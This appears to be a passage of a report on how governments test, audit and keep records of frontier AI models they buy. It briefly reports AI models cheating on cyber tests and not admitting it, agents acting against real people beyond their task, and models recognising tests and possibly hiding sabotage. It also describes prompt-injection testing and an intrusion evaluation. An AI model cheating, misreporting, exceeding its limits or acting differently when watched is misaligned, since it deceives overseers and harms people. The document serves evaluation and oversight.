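The benefits office can build its own test from closed appeals that were never public and have its caseworkers write the answers. It should deliberately include rare and difficult cases, and analyse them separately so that they don't distort the overall rate. A supplier that hosts the model will receive the questions, even if the contract restricts how it can use them, so the office should keep the answers to itself and hold back some cases for the final decision.

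Someone also has to check how the model got its answers. An automatic marker gives full marks to a model that finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't have looked, but that answer won't be there in real work. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models AISI tested cheated on cyber tasks and that most did not admit it when asked.

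### The whole system, with its tools and users

Officials will use the model together with its standing instructions, a search tool and an interface, and any of these can cause a failure. For example, the search tool may retrieve the wrong regulation, which the model then summarises accurately. The office therefore needs to test the whole system with the people who will use it. Abbasi and colleagues warn that an override button can be useless in practice because the interface is poor or staff have too little time.

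The office can measure oversight by planting errors in some summaries and counting how many the caseworkers find. If the model fails on 1 appeal in 100 and the caseworkers catch 80 percent of failures, a failure gets through in 1 appeal in 500. The catch rate will probably fall after launch, because people who have read hundreds of good summaries stop checking them closely. A trial of several weeks therefore gives a better estimate of the catch rate than a trial of one afternoon.

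An agent that can send messages or change records could do damage during the test itself. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, beyond the limits of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most of its work around the start of October. It tightened controls on internet access, monitored evaluations as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. A benefits office testing a new agent should likewise give it copies of records and dummy accounts.

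### Testing against attackers

The 3/*n* arithmetic doesn't work for security, because an attacker doesn't choose requests at random. A weakness that ordinary users would meet once in a million requests is a serious problem if an attacker can find it and use it every day.

The benefits office's main worry is hijacking, in which somebody hides instructions for the model in material it will read, such as an appellant's letter. CAISI tests for this by putting a model in a simulated office and using the office's email, calendar and documents to try to make it carry out four malicious tasks. CAISI first selected the most effective of 31 public attacks for each combination of model, task and route, then measured how often they worked in new scenarios. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then ran software that develops new attacks on each model and improves them over many attempts. GLM-5.2 appeared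 to resist these for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. An agency that tried only the public attacks would have missed that difference.

GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests in conversation, but when CAISI tested it as an agent, it refused none of the ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software. An agency that plans to use a model as an agent therefore has to test the model's refusals in that role. It should also check for excessive refusals, like those that troubled the CDC.

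### Is the model served the model tested?

A test result applies only to the configuration tested, so the agency has to record the model version, standing instructions, filters, connected tools and settings. If the agency holds the weights, it can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. It can compare the hash with the developer's and check it again each time the system starts. It should also record the precision at which the server stores the weights, since many hosts round them to save memory.

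An agency that rents a model can require version pinning in the contract, in which the supplier keeps the service on one fixed version until the agency approves a change. The agency never sees the model file, so it has to trust the version number the supplier reports. It can check for unapproved changes by sending the same private questions at regular intervals and comparing the answers. The model's answers vary from run to run, so the comparison must be statistical. The agency needs about 430 questions in each round to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95 to 90 percent, and it will usually miss smaller changes.

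In 2024 Irena Gao and colleagues at Stanford University tested 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave measurably different answers from the weights Meta had published.

To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them at the reduced precision that Z.ai appears to use, and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to rule out configuration errors. It did not test Z.ai's own service or any other commercial host, and it warned that results there could differ, especially on security. An agency that rents GLM-5.2 from a commercial host therefore can't assume that CAISI's results apply.

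Buyers of American models have a related problem, because CAISI tested capabilities and security on different configurations. It measured the capabilities of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their external filters off, to find the most they could do. It measured their security with the filters on, as the public gets them. A customer will receive only the version with filters on.

### Models that recognise a test

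The arithmetic also holds only if a model behaves in service as it did in the test. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and testing may miss hidden harmful behaviour because nothing in the test triggers it. OpenAI lists findings about evaluation awareness among the limits of its safety results. AISI reported in April that an agent in an isolated test environment had identified the institute by name, despite initial countermeasures.

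In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models sabotaged safety research when used as coding assistants. They found no confirmed case. This is mildly reassuring, though two of the models often declined to do the research, which left less behaviour to judge. More trials of the same kind can't rule out hidden sabotage, because a model that recognises one trial as a test may recognise the others too. An agency can make its test as similar to ordinary work as possible, but it should also limit what the model can do and keep checking samples of live work.

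### The decision

The agency should write its acceptance rule before it sees the results, because by then both staff and suppliers will want the system to pass. Suppose the benefits office tests 3,000 appeals and has caseworkers check every summary, for about $90,000. Six summaries fail, which gives an observed failure rate of 1 in 500 and an upper bound of about 1 in 250, far better than the caseworkers' own rate of 1 in 50. But all six failures are on handwritten appeals. The office might accept the system for typed appeals, leave the handwritten ones to staff, and ask the supplier for a fix.

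A cautious office would then begin with a small share of its appeals and have staff check every summary for the first few weeks. The acceptance record should include the configuration, the test results, the permitted tasks, the changes that require a new test and the name of the official who decided. A separate official still has to grant the authorization to operate, and can use the security results when making that decision.

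### Who tests models for governments

Few agencies can do all of this alone, but government institutes can help with some of it. One is CAISI, a part of NIST that the Biden administration founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and the Trump administration renamed in June 2025. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That month it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers often give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their older agreements, that participation is voluntary, and that no statute gives CAISI permanent standing.

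CAISI's agreement with GSA may be its most useful one for public buyers. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) mentions the partnership, and NIST says the partnership will support evaluation at the procurement stage for the USAi platform. If GSA shares the results, a small agency could start from a government test of the available models and spend its own money on the test questions only it can write.

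*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House has a separate testing framework, which is also voluntary. The administration had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Buyers can't judge what a pass means without reading the rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country shouldn't accept AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions, without verifiable evidence.

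AISI is a directorate of Britain's science department and depends on the same kind of cooperation. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get the two companies' new models. AISI nonetheless tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before its release, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Still, a government that relies on AISI's results should plan for the possibility that AISI never receives a particular model.

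In July the two institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks. Their separate estimates of how far open models lag vary with the test. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall, while AISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

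Defence testers have more formal power but use it mainly on weapons. Congress created the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, and a major weapon generally can't enter full production until the director has reported on how it performs in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut the director's staff by about half, to 46. A rented language model doesn't normally count as a major weapon, so most of the testing falls to the Chief Digital and AI Office and the units that use the model. Published results on language models are scarce. In one exercise the Chief Digital and AI Office announced in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three models on clinical notes and medical advice, and recorded over 800 possible weaknesses or biases.

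### What a buyer can learn from Zero Energy

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on December 1, 2026, describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with realistic defences and no deliberate way in. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target.

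Each model started without login credentials on a machine connected to the network, and had to obtain the secret that would give it control of the research department's systems. It received no other guidance. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median times and costs.

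| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI had expected no public model to finish Zero Energy in 2026. But several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and one standard Windows protection was off. A router error also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. However, AISI says more computing or a human guide might have improved the models' results.

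Twelve successes in twelve runs put the success rate above about 78 percent, by the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule. That figure applies only to this network, and AISI has a sample of one for estimating how often the model would break into others. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

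Zero Energy shows the benefits office that it shouldn't rely on internal network defences alone to contain an agent this capable, so it should give the agent few permissions and monitor it. The paper doesn't show how well GPT-6.2 Astra summarises appeals, or how often the public version, with its safeguards on, would attempt an intrusion. The office also has reason to review its own network security whether or not it buys the model, because attackers may obtain similar tools. Haigh expects open-weight models to have this capability during 2027 and advises organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

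## Auditing the supplier and the running service

The benefits office needs an audit to find out whether the developer protects its weights from thieves, whether the summaries are still accurate nine months after the acceptance test, or whether the contract was worth the money. The acceptance test can't show any of these. In an audit, somebody other than the supplier's own team uses evidence to check whether claims are true or duties have been met. The office might audit the developer, the service its staff use, or the public programme that pays for the service.

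| | Developer's safety and security practice | Service as delivered | Public programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | A specialist firm or a government institute | The agency's evaluators or a firm they hire | An inspector general or a national audit office such as GAO |
| Access needed | Models with their filters off, training records, internal documents, staff | Logs of requests and answers, staff decisions, outcomes of cases | Contracts, invoices, usage records, officials |
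| Evidence that counts | Repeated tests, records of release decisions, interviews | Marked samples, comparisons between groups and over time | Bills matched to usage, results compared with offices that lack the tool |
| After a failure | A corrective plan, then suspension or termination | A fix or a return to an older version, and a review of affected cases | Recommendations, recovery of overpayments, a smaller budget |

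A good result in one audit is weak evidence of how the others will turn out. A developer with excellent security can supply a poor summariser, and even a good summariser wastes money if caseworkers rewrite everything it produces.

### Following the money

The benefits office's gateway already counts the tokens sent to and received from the model, so a programme auditor can multiply these counts by the contract prices and compare the total with the supplier's invoice. The two may differ because some suppliers also charge for tokens that a model generates while working towards an answer but never displays. The contract should require the supplier to itemise these tokens.

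Results are harder to audit than bills. If half of the regional offices get the summaries in spring and the rest in autumn, the auditor can compare how quickly the two groups decide appeals in the meantime, and how often a tribunal overturns their decisions. If every office starts on the same day, the auditor can only compare results before and after, and any other change that year could distort the comparison.

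US auditors have legal rights to much of this material. Inspectors general can subpoena documents, and other transaction agreements worth more than $5 million must generally let GAO examine the company's records. Congress can also ask suppliers for information directly. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that President Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House of such requests and work with it on them. According to Legal 500, the scrutiny Democrats have promised extends to Pentagon contracting, so the directive may well cause disputes in 2027.

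### Auditing a service in Barcelona

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of a hiring service that Barcelona's city council provides through its agency Barcelona Activa. The agency's analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a private company's platform, and send employers a shortlist. TalentClue isn't a frontier model, but the arrangement is similar because a public body relies on a closed system it doesn't control.

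Galdón-Clavell, who works for the auditing firm Eticas, analysed about 497,000 records that matched candidates with vacancies between 2017 and 2022. She divided each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Overall, men and women were selected at about the same rate, but for jobs with mid-range salaries the ratio for women was 0.786. Non-binary candidates reached the shortlist at 0.295 times the rate of men, although there were only 285 of them. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the records, though people of that age make up 15.6 percent of the city's labour force.

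The ratio for women is only just under 0.8, and the statistical test, which establishes that the ratio differs from equality, doesn't establish that it is below that threshold. The absence of older candidates is harder to explain away. A test of TalentClue alone would probably have missed this, since it would have started from the candidates already in the system.

The auditor could not determine where the disparities came from. The vendor did not disclose its matching rules to the agency or the auditor, and the agency had kept no record of the keywords its analysts chose, the candidates the platform left out, or the analysts' reasons for rejecting people. The agency could have recorded its analysts' choices without anyone's permission. The benefits office can avoid this problem by logging from the first day which documents its search tool retrieves, which model version answers, and what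 caseworkers correct.

A government also has to repeat the audit. In Barcelona, the shortlisting gap between men and women narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of either year would have given a misleading picture of the other.

### Four levels of assurance for developers

An agency's own logs contain almost nothing about how a developer guards its weights or decides that a model is safe to release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for auditing these practices. A level describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, whether good or bad, so an auditor could find with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

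A Level 1 audit, which gives limited assurance, usually takes a few weeks. The auditor gets access to several versions of one system, can turn its safety filters on and off, and sees a small number of internal documents. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, tries to break the safeguards and interviews a few key staff. The audit can reveal abilities that standard tests bring out, or a glaring gap between a company's policy and its paperwork. It won't reveal a system the company didn't mention, because the auditor accepts most of the company's statements. A few reviews have reached this level. In one of them, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models commit sabotage.

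Level 2, moderate assurance, takes months and relies mainly on evidence the auditor gathers directly. The company provides samples of its training logs, records of its computer use, past incident reports and minutes of its decisions. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests, interviews staff in several departments and asks whether they actually followed the release procedure. Statistical signatures help the auditor confirm that customers receive the model under examination. Auditors can catch carelessness and selective reporting in the areas they sample, but they can miss problems elsewhere, and a company that sets out to deceive them may succeed.

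At level 3, high assurance, the auditors stay for years and may examine any system, decision or message relevant to safety and security. They have full access to the weights and training data, and software alerts them to changes in the models or unexplained use of computing power. The certificate they issue lapses automatically if the company makes a material change. An audit at this level should expose most concealment, including a large secret training run, unless somebody has tampered with the monitoring.

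Few public buyers would need Level 4, very high assurance, which assumes that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. It adds tamper-evident records, physical inspection of chips, unannounced visits, rewards for whistleblowers and several audit teams that work independently. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from arms control and suggest that it could be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

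| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

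Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for every frontier developer, and level 2 for the leading ones soon. They also want governments to make audits a condition of purchase, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence.

A $1 million audit would add nearly 6 percent to the $18 million yearly bill in the earlier hosting example, which is a lot for one agency. But much of what the auditor learns about a developer is useful to all its customers. If the 28 federal agencies that held AI contracts in the earlier count shared the cost, each would pay about $36,000. GSA or a similar central buyer therefore has good reason to commission the audit.

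Sharing audits works less well when agencies use different products. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer may give a government a version with different safeguards. Claude Gov was such a version, so an audit of commercial Claude would not have covered its filters. Even an audit of the right version can go out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit list the version, settings and other conditions it depends on, and expire when any of them changes. Governance and security culture change slowly, so a deep review once or twice a year may be enough. A new release or a serious incident needs its own review, and automated monitoring has to cover day-to-day changes.

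### Who should do the auditing

Brundage and colleagues want private firms and non-profits to carry out most audits, under public oversight. Government institutes such as CAISI and AISI can test models, but most governments struggle to recruit and retain enough specialists and to keep up with a fast-moving industry. Dividing the work also prevents any single institution from controlling all oversight. The state would accredit auditors, set rules for their independence and penalise negligent ones. The main precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron's collapse to supervise the auditors of listed companies. A similar body for AI could pay more than the civil service does.

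Accounting also provides the best evidence against the proposal. Private auditors approved the accounts of Enron and of Wirecard, a German payments company, for years before the frauds came to light. A company usually chooses and pays its auditor, and an auditor who wants next year's work has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result. In other fields, rules often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once one client supplies 10 to 15 percent of its fees. Frontier developers are so few that a specialist firm might have only five clients, each supplying 20 percent. Many of the people best qualified to audit the developers also own shares in them.

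New York City's experience with private audits is discouraging. Since 2023 the city has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study that found only 5 percent of the employers covered had published an audit, and 96 percent of published audits reported passing results. The public cannot tell whether the tools were good or employers withheld bad results.

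Brundage and colleagues recognise the danger. They would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the companies they audit, require a gap before people move between auditor and developer, and have somebody other than the developer pay for audits at level 3. A public buyer can choose the auditor and pay the fee itself at lower levels too, so that the auditor depends on the buyer for future work. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, and may gain if governments require audits. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but somebody else should decide how much auditing is enough.

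Under the proposal, the full report goes to the developer's board and sometimes to a regulator, other officials may get a lightly redacted version, and the public gets a summary. An agency that sees only the summary can't judge whether the auditor examined the right things, so its contract should give cleared officials the right to read the full report. If a developer refuses an auditor access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should count the refusal against the developer.

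The state also needs enough expertise to choose the right level, read the report and notice what is missing. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after the US aviation regulator had delegated much of the model's certification work to Boeing. The case for state auditors is even stronger for classified systems, because they already have security clearances and know about threats the government can't share widely.

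But governments have conflicts of interest too. After the dispute over Claude, outsiders would have reason to distrust a Pentagon audit of Anthropic, or of any company in which the state held shares. A practical mixture is for private auditors to do most of the work and for a public team outside the purchasing department to repeat a random sample of it with the same access.

### RAND's four compliance models

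An auditor can find a fault, but somebody else has to make the company fix it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research organisation RAND, examines seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It then proposes three compliance regimes for AI developers and compares them with voluntary cooperation. All four approaches aim to protect AI systems from theft, misuse and tampering, so even full compliance would not ensure that a system is accurate.

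| Model | Who must comply | Strongest sanction | RAND's rating of security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Developers of high-risk models, sorted by the computing power used in training | Fines, or a halt to training or deployment | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium |
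| Certification by an industry body | Developers that join | Loss of certification, with publicity | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | None | Low | Light |

The first model needs an act of Congress. In RAND's example, fines for critical violations would start at $10 million and grow daily until the developer fixed the fault, though the total might be capped at 2 percent of its annual revenue. The industry body would depend largely on members' fear of bad publicity, and a developer that disliked the standards could stay out.

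Authorisation for federal use is the most relevant approach for public buyers. Agencies can already use frontier models through government-approved cloud services, but the approval doesn't require developers to apply the same controls to the computers on which they build the models. An attacker could tamper with a model there before it reached the approved service. RAND's plan would close this gap through OMB guidance, a new procurement clause and an extension of FedRAMP, the GSA programme that approves cloud services.

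A GSA office would rate the likely harm from tampering as low, moderate or high, depending on the data and decisions involved. The developer would choose an accredited outside assessor to test its security, then submit a security plan. If the plan met the standard, the office would grant an authorisation for perhaps two years. During that time the developer would have to scan for weaknesses, report incidents, undergo periodic audits and repeat the assessment after major updates. If the developer failed to correct a fault, the office could bar it from new federal work, revoke its authorisation and warn the agencies that use its models.

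The government can enforce the plan by declining to buy. But the developer chooses its own assessor, which invites leniency, as it does when companies choose their own financial auditors. A developer that issues a major update every four months would also need about six reassessments in two years. Revocation hurts the agencies as well as the developer. When Trump banned Anthropic's technology, even the Pentagon got six months to phase it out. Officials who have no replacement ready will be tempted to extend the deadline for a fix repeatedly.

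### Suppliers' reports about themselves

Many public bodies have no auditor or authorisation scheme and ask the supplier to fill in a form. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studies one such form, the AI FactSheet. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, wrote the form's 23 open-ended questions, which cover a system's design, data, testing and governance. More than 300 public organisations have used the form.

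Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed 9 people from vendors and 10 from public bodies, for a total of about 20 hours. Two team members with expertise in AI evaluation reviewed 39 completed FactSheets, and the team spent months observing the coalition's work. Officials wanted to use the FactSheets to check risks and decide what to buy. Vendors often treated them as marketing, or as a chore that carried little risk. The answers frequently lacked the detail about design, testing and governance that officials needed.

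The vendors understandably held back, because they worried about lawsuits and competitors, didn't know how readers would interpret their answers, and gained little by saying more. The coalition mainly checked that the forms were complete, and left each government to judge the quality of the answers. Kuehnert and colleagues still found the FactSheets useful for starting a conversation, and recommend combining them with tests or outside evaluation.

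The sample is small, and eight of the nine vendor interviewees worked for organisations with 50 people or fewer, so the findings may not fully apply to frontier developers. Large developers have more staff to write documentation but also more to lose from a frank answer. The forms would probably improve if agencies asked for evidence they could check, such as the number of failures in the last 1,000 trials, with the test cases available for inspection. Suppliers can answer an open request such as "Describe your testing" with marketing copy.

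### The "unbiased AI" rule, from order to enforcement

Federal rules on ideological bias in language models also begin with suppliers' documents, but they add a deadline and a penalty. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. He argued that ideological training had made some models less accurate, citing one that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. He presented the order as a condition on what the government buys, not as a rule for the private market.

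The order has two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them not to manipulate answers to favour an ideology. A developer may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

On December 11, 2025, OMB issued memorandum M-26-04, which instructs agencies to apply the principles. Agencies must include the principles in contracts for language models, consider similar terms for other AI, and give users a way to report answers that violate them. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures. The Pentagon issued its guidance to contracting staff that October, about seven months after the deadline.

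MeriTalk reports that the guidance supplies standard wording for solicitations and contracts. Officials may ask a supplier for its acceptable use policy, model documentation and complaints channel. For riskier systems, they may also ask for details of training, evaluations and content moderation. John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, told staff that they must comply but may tailor the wording to each purchase.

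Suppose an analyst asks a model about the effects of immigration on wages and reports the answer as slanted. If the contracting officer agrees that it looks like a violation, they send the contractor a written notice. The contractor has 15 business days to respond, though a repair may take longer. It might defend the answer with evidence, argue that the analyst's question invited a one-sided reply, or offer to change the model's standing instructions. If the contractor fails to take the corrective action the department requires, it is in breach of a material term, which can justify ending the contract. The order also tells agencies that terminate for this reason to charge the supplier for removing the model.

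Few duties in AI contracts have such a complete path from rule to penalty, but it is hard to decide what counts as a violation. An official can check whether a model gives the right date for a battle, but economists disagree about how immigration affects wages, so there is no agreed answer to check against. Two officials might report the same answer as biased in opposite directions. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so suppliers may suspect that officials will look harder for one kind of slant than for another. This much discretion gives a contracting officer considerable power over a company whose politics the administration dislikes.

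The administration can reply that buyers often impose standards that call for judgment, and that the contractor gets a chance to respond. Better evidence would make this reply more convincing. A single answer from the AI system proves little, so the department could ask it several hundred paired questions that differ only in the party or group they mention. Reviewers would mark the answers without knowing which version of the question each came from, and the department would act only if the difference exceeded a limit in the contract.

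Smaller suppliers have a further complaint. The guidance extends to subcontractors, and a small firm that builds on another company's model may know little about how that model was trained. The firm would have three weeks to get an explanation from a developer that may not regard it as an important customer. If keeping the documents and answering notices costs $100,000 a year, that is 10 percent of a $1 million contract but 0.1 percent of a $100 million one. The evidence that such costs drive firms away comes from older rules. Mitch and colleagues report that many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, see the Pentagon's requirements for cybersecurity and classified information as significant barriers, and that some give up defence work. Contracting officers could spare small suppliers some of these costs by using their freedom to tailor the wording.

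### The White House accord and pending legislation

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement with Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provides for an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Its promise of an auditor could mean anything from a three-week review at level 1 to years of unrestricted access at level 3. An agency can make that promise enforceable by writing the level, the auditor's access and the right to see the report into its own contract.

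Congress may impose firmer duties on the Pentagon's suppliers. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed in October. It would give the defence secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to disclose their security measures, who has access to the model weights, and any occasion when a model evaded its safeguards or acted without instructions. They would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery. They would have to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem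 was material.

This would tell the Pentagon much more about models already in use. But the companies would supply the information, and they would also decide when a problem had become material, which would start the seven days. They would have more reason to be accurate than vendors filling in a FactSheet, because knowingly making a false statement to the government can be a crime. Outside checks on a sample of the reports would still help.

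The $100 million threshold also needs a careful definition. The Pentagon at first committed only about 1 percent of the $200 million ceiling on OpenAI's agreement. If the threshold counts money committed, a company could supply models for important work long before the rules applied to it.

The proposal would become law most quickly as part of the annual defence authorisation act. In July, well before Banks and Gillibrand announced their bill, the House passed its version of the act for fiscal 2027 by 216 votes to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field 2026) lists a House provision for risk-based surveillance of contractors' business systems, but that term normally refers to systems such as accounting and purchasing. House and Senate leaders have since agreed to add to the final act three bills that restrict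 exports of chips and chip-making equipment (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). As of December 4, negotiators had not released the final text, so it was not known whether the act would include the duties that Banks and Gillibrand proposed.

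## Keeping account of models, licences and computing capacity

An auditor can examine only the systems an agency knows it has. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February 2026, each agency had to find out where it was running Claude, including inside products bought from other firms. Good records would have made that search quick.

A public buyer of AI has four kinds of stock to look after: rights to use models, accelerators (the specialised processors that run models), alternative models it has already tested, and models that are still up to date. It can run short of the first three, and a model goes out of date even though its file stays the same. There is little point in counting copies of a model, because a server can duplicate the weights in minutes and running them doesn't use them up.

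| Stock | What to record | How it runs out or spoils | How to replenish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights the state holds | Each version, copy and licence | Better models appear, or the licence ends | Obtain the next version |
| Paid access | Users, tokens, prices and end dates | Staff spend the budget, or the contract expires | Renew, or buy elsewhere |
| Computing capacity | Accelerators in use, spare and on order | Demand grows, and machines age | Order machines, or reserve someone else's |
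| Tested substitutes | The tasks each model has passed, and when | The model or the work changes | Repeat the acceptance test |

Officials and outside groups have published proposals for reserving computing capacity, sharing models between agencies and protecting weights from theft. The other methods discussed below are adapted from warehouse management (reorder points), software contracts (escrow) and the care of nuclear weapons (yearly certification). Success in those fields is only indirect evidence that these methods would work for frontier models.

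### What the US inventories leave out

Federal law requires civilian agencies to list their uses of AI every year. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 uses for 2025, up 105 percent from 1,757 in 2024. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* puts the 2024 total at 2,133, which makes the increase about 70 percent. Late additions to the 2024 list would explain the higher figure. Neither percentage is a good measure of growth in actual use, partly because NASA changed its reporting.

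OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts defence and intelligence uses, national security systems and most research. It also lets agencies report 20 common uses in bulk, unless the use is high-impact. These include drafting documents, summarising long reports and writing code, which are typical jobs for a chatbot, so the inventory covers frontier models especially poorly. FedScoop quotes an OMB official as saying that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. A deployment of that size might not have its own entry in the inventory.

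Agencies can also withhold entries from the public where the law allows. The Justice Department published 315 entries and acknowledged that its list was incomplete, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that the inventories omit AI used by the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting office. It also found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the risk information OMB requires.

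Entries in agencies' lists of AI uses are hard to follow from year to year because some agencies don't keep the permanent identifiers OMB asks for. Brookings used agency and name to match more than 1,000 uses, roughly half of the 2024 total, between the 2024 and 2025 lists. Without an identifier, a system that changes its name looks like one retirement and one new purchase. Agencies can drop retired uses, about 9 percent of the 2025 list, after reporting them as retired for one year.

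GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' early lists of AI uses. Two lists included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. Some agencies now do more than the minimum. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* includes estimated licence counts for common uses, which a buyer needs before renewing a subscription. EPA published its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) in February and revised it in April and May.

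### Defence lists

The Pentagon keeps its own AI inventory. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that the first version left out classified activities, which officials said they would add later. The Pentagon has since produced a plan for gathering the information, but it has not finished the directive that will divide responsibility for AI among its parts. Until it does, each part can reasonably assume that another is keeping the inventory. In August 2026 officials expected to complete the directive by April 2027.

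Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026) gave officials 90 days to issue a policy on AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. Such reports may help Congress and auditors with clearances, even if the public never sees them.

The Pentagon also has trouble keeping track of ordinary equipment. For GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2026), auditors looked for a sample of Air Force equipment at five contractors' facilities. They couldn't find about a third of the items sampled from one of the three record systems they checked, including an oscilloscope and a heater. It is harder to notice when a contractor keeps an unrecorded copy of a model or lets a licence lapse, because no physical item is missing.

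### A register that officials can use

OMB's inventory has one entry for each use, but a model may serve hundreds of uses and a use may involve several models. A working register therefore needs a separate entry for each deployed model, linked to everything that depends on it. The table shows such an entry for the benefits office's summariser and how much of that information OMB requests.

| Field | Example entry | In OMB's 2025 inventory |
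|---|---|---|
| Version | Developer, model, version number, filters and standing instructions | No, only the vendor's name |
| Location | Supplier's cloud, eastern region | No |
| Owner | Head of appeals, with a named deputy | Partly, as a bureau and an email address |
| Permitted use | Summaries of typed appeals, checked by a caseworker | Partly, as a purpose and a description of outputs |
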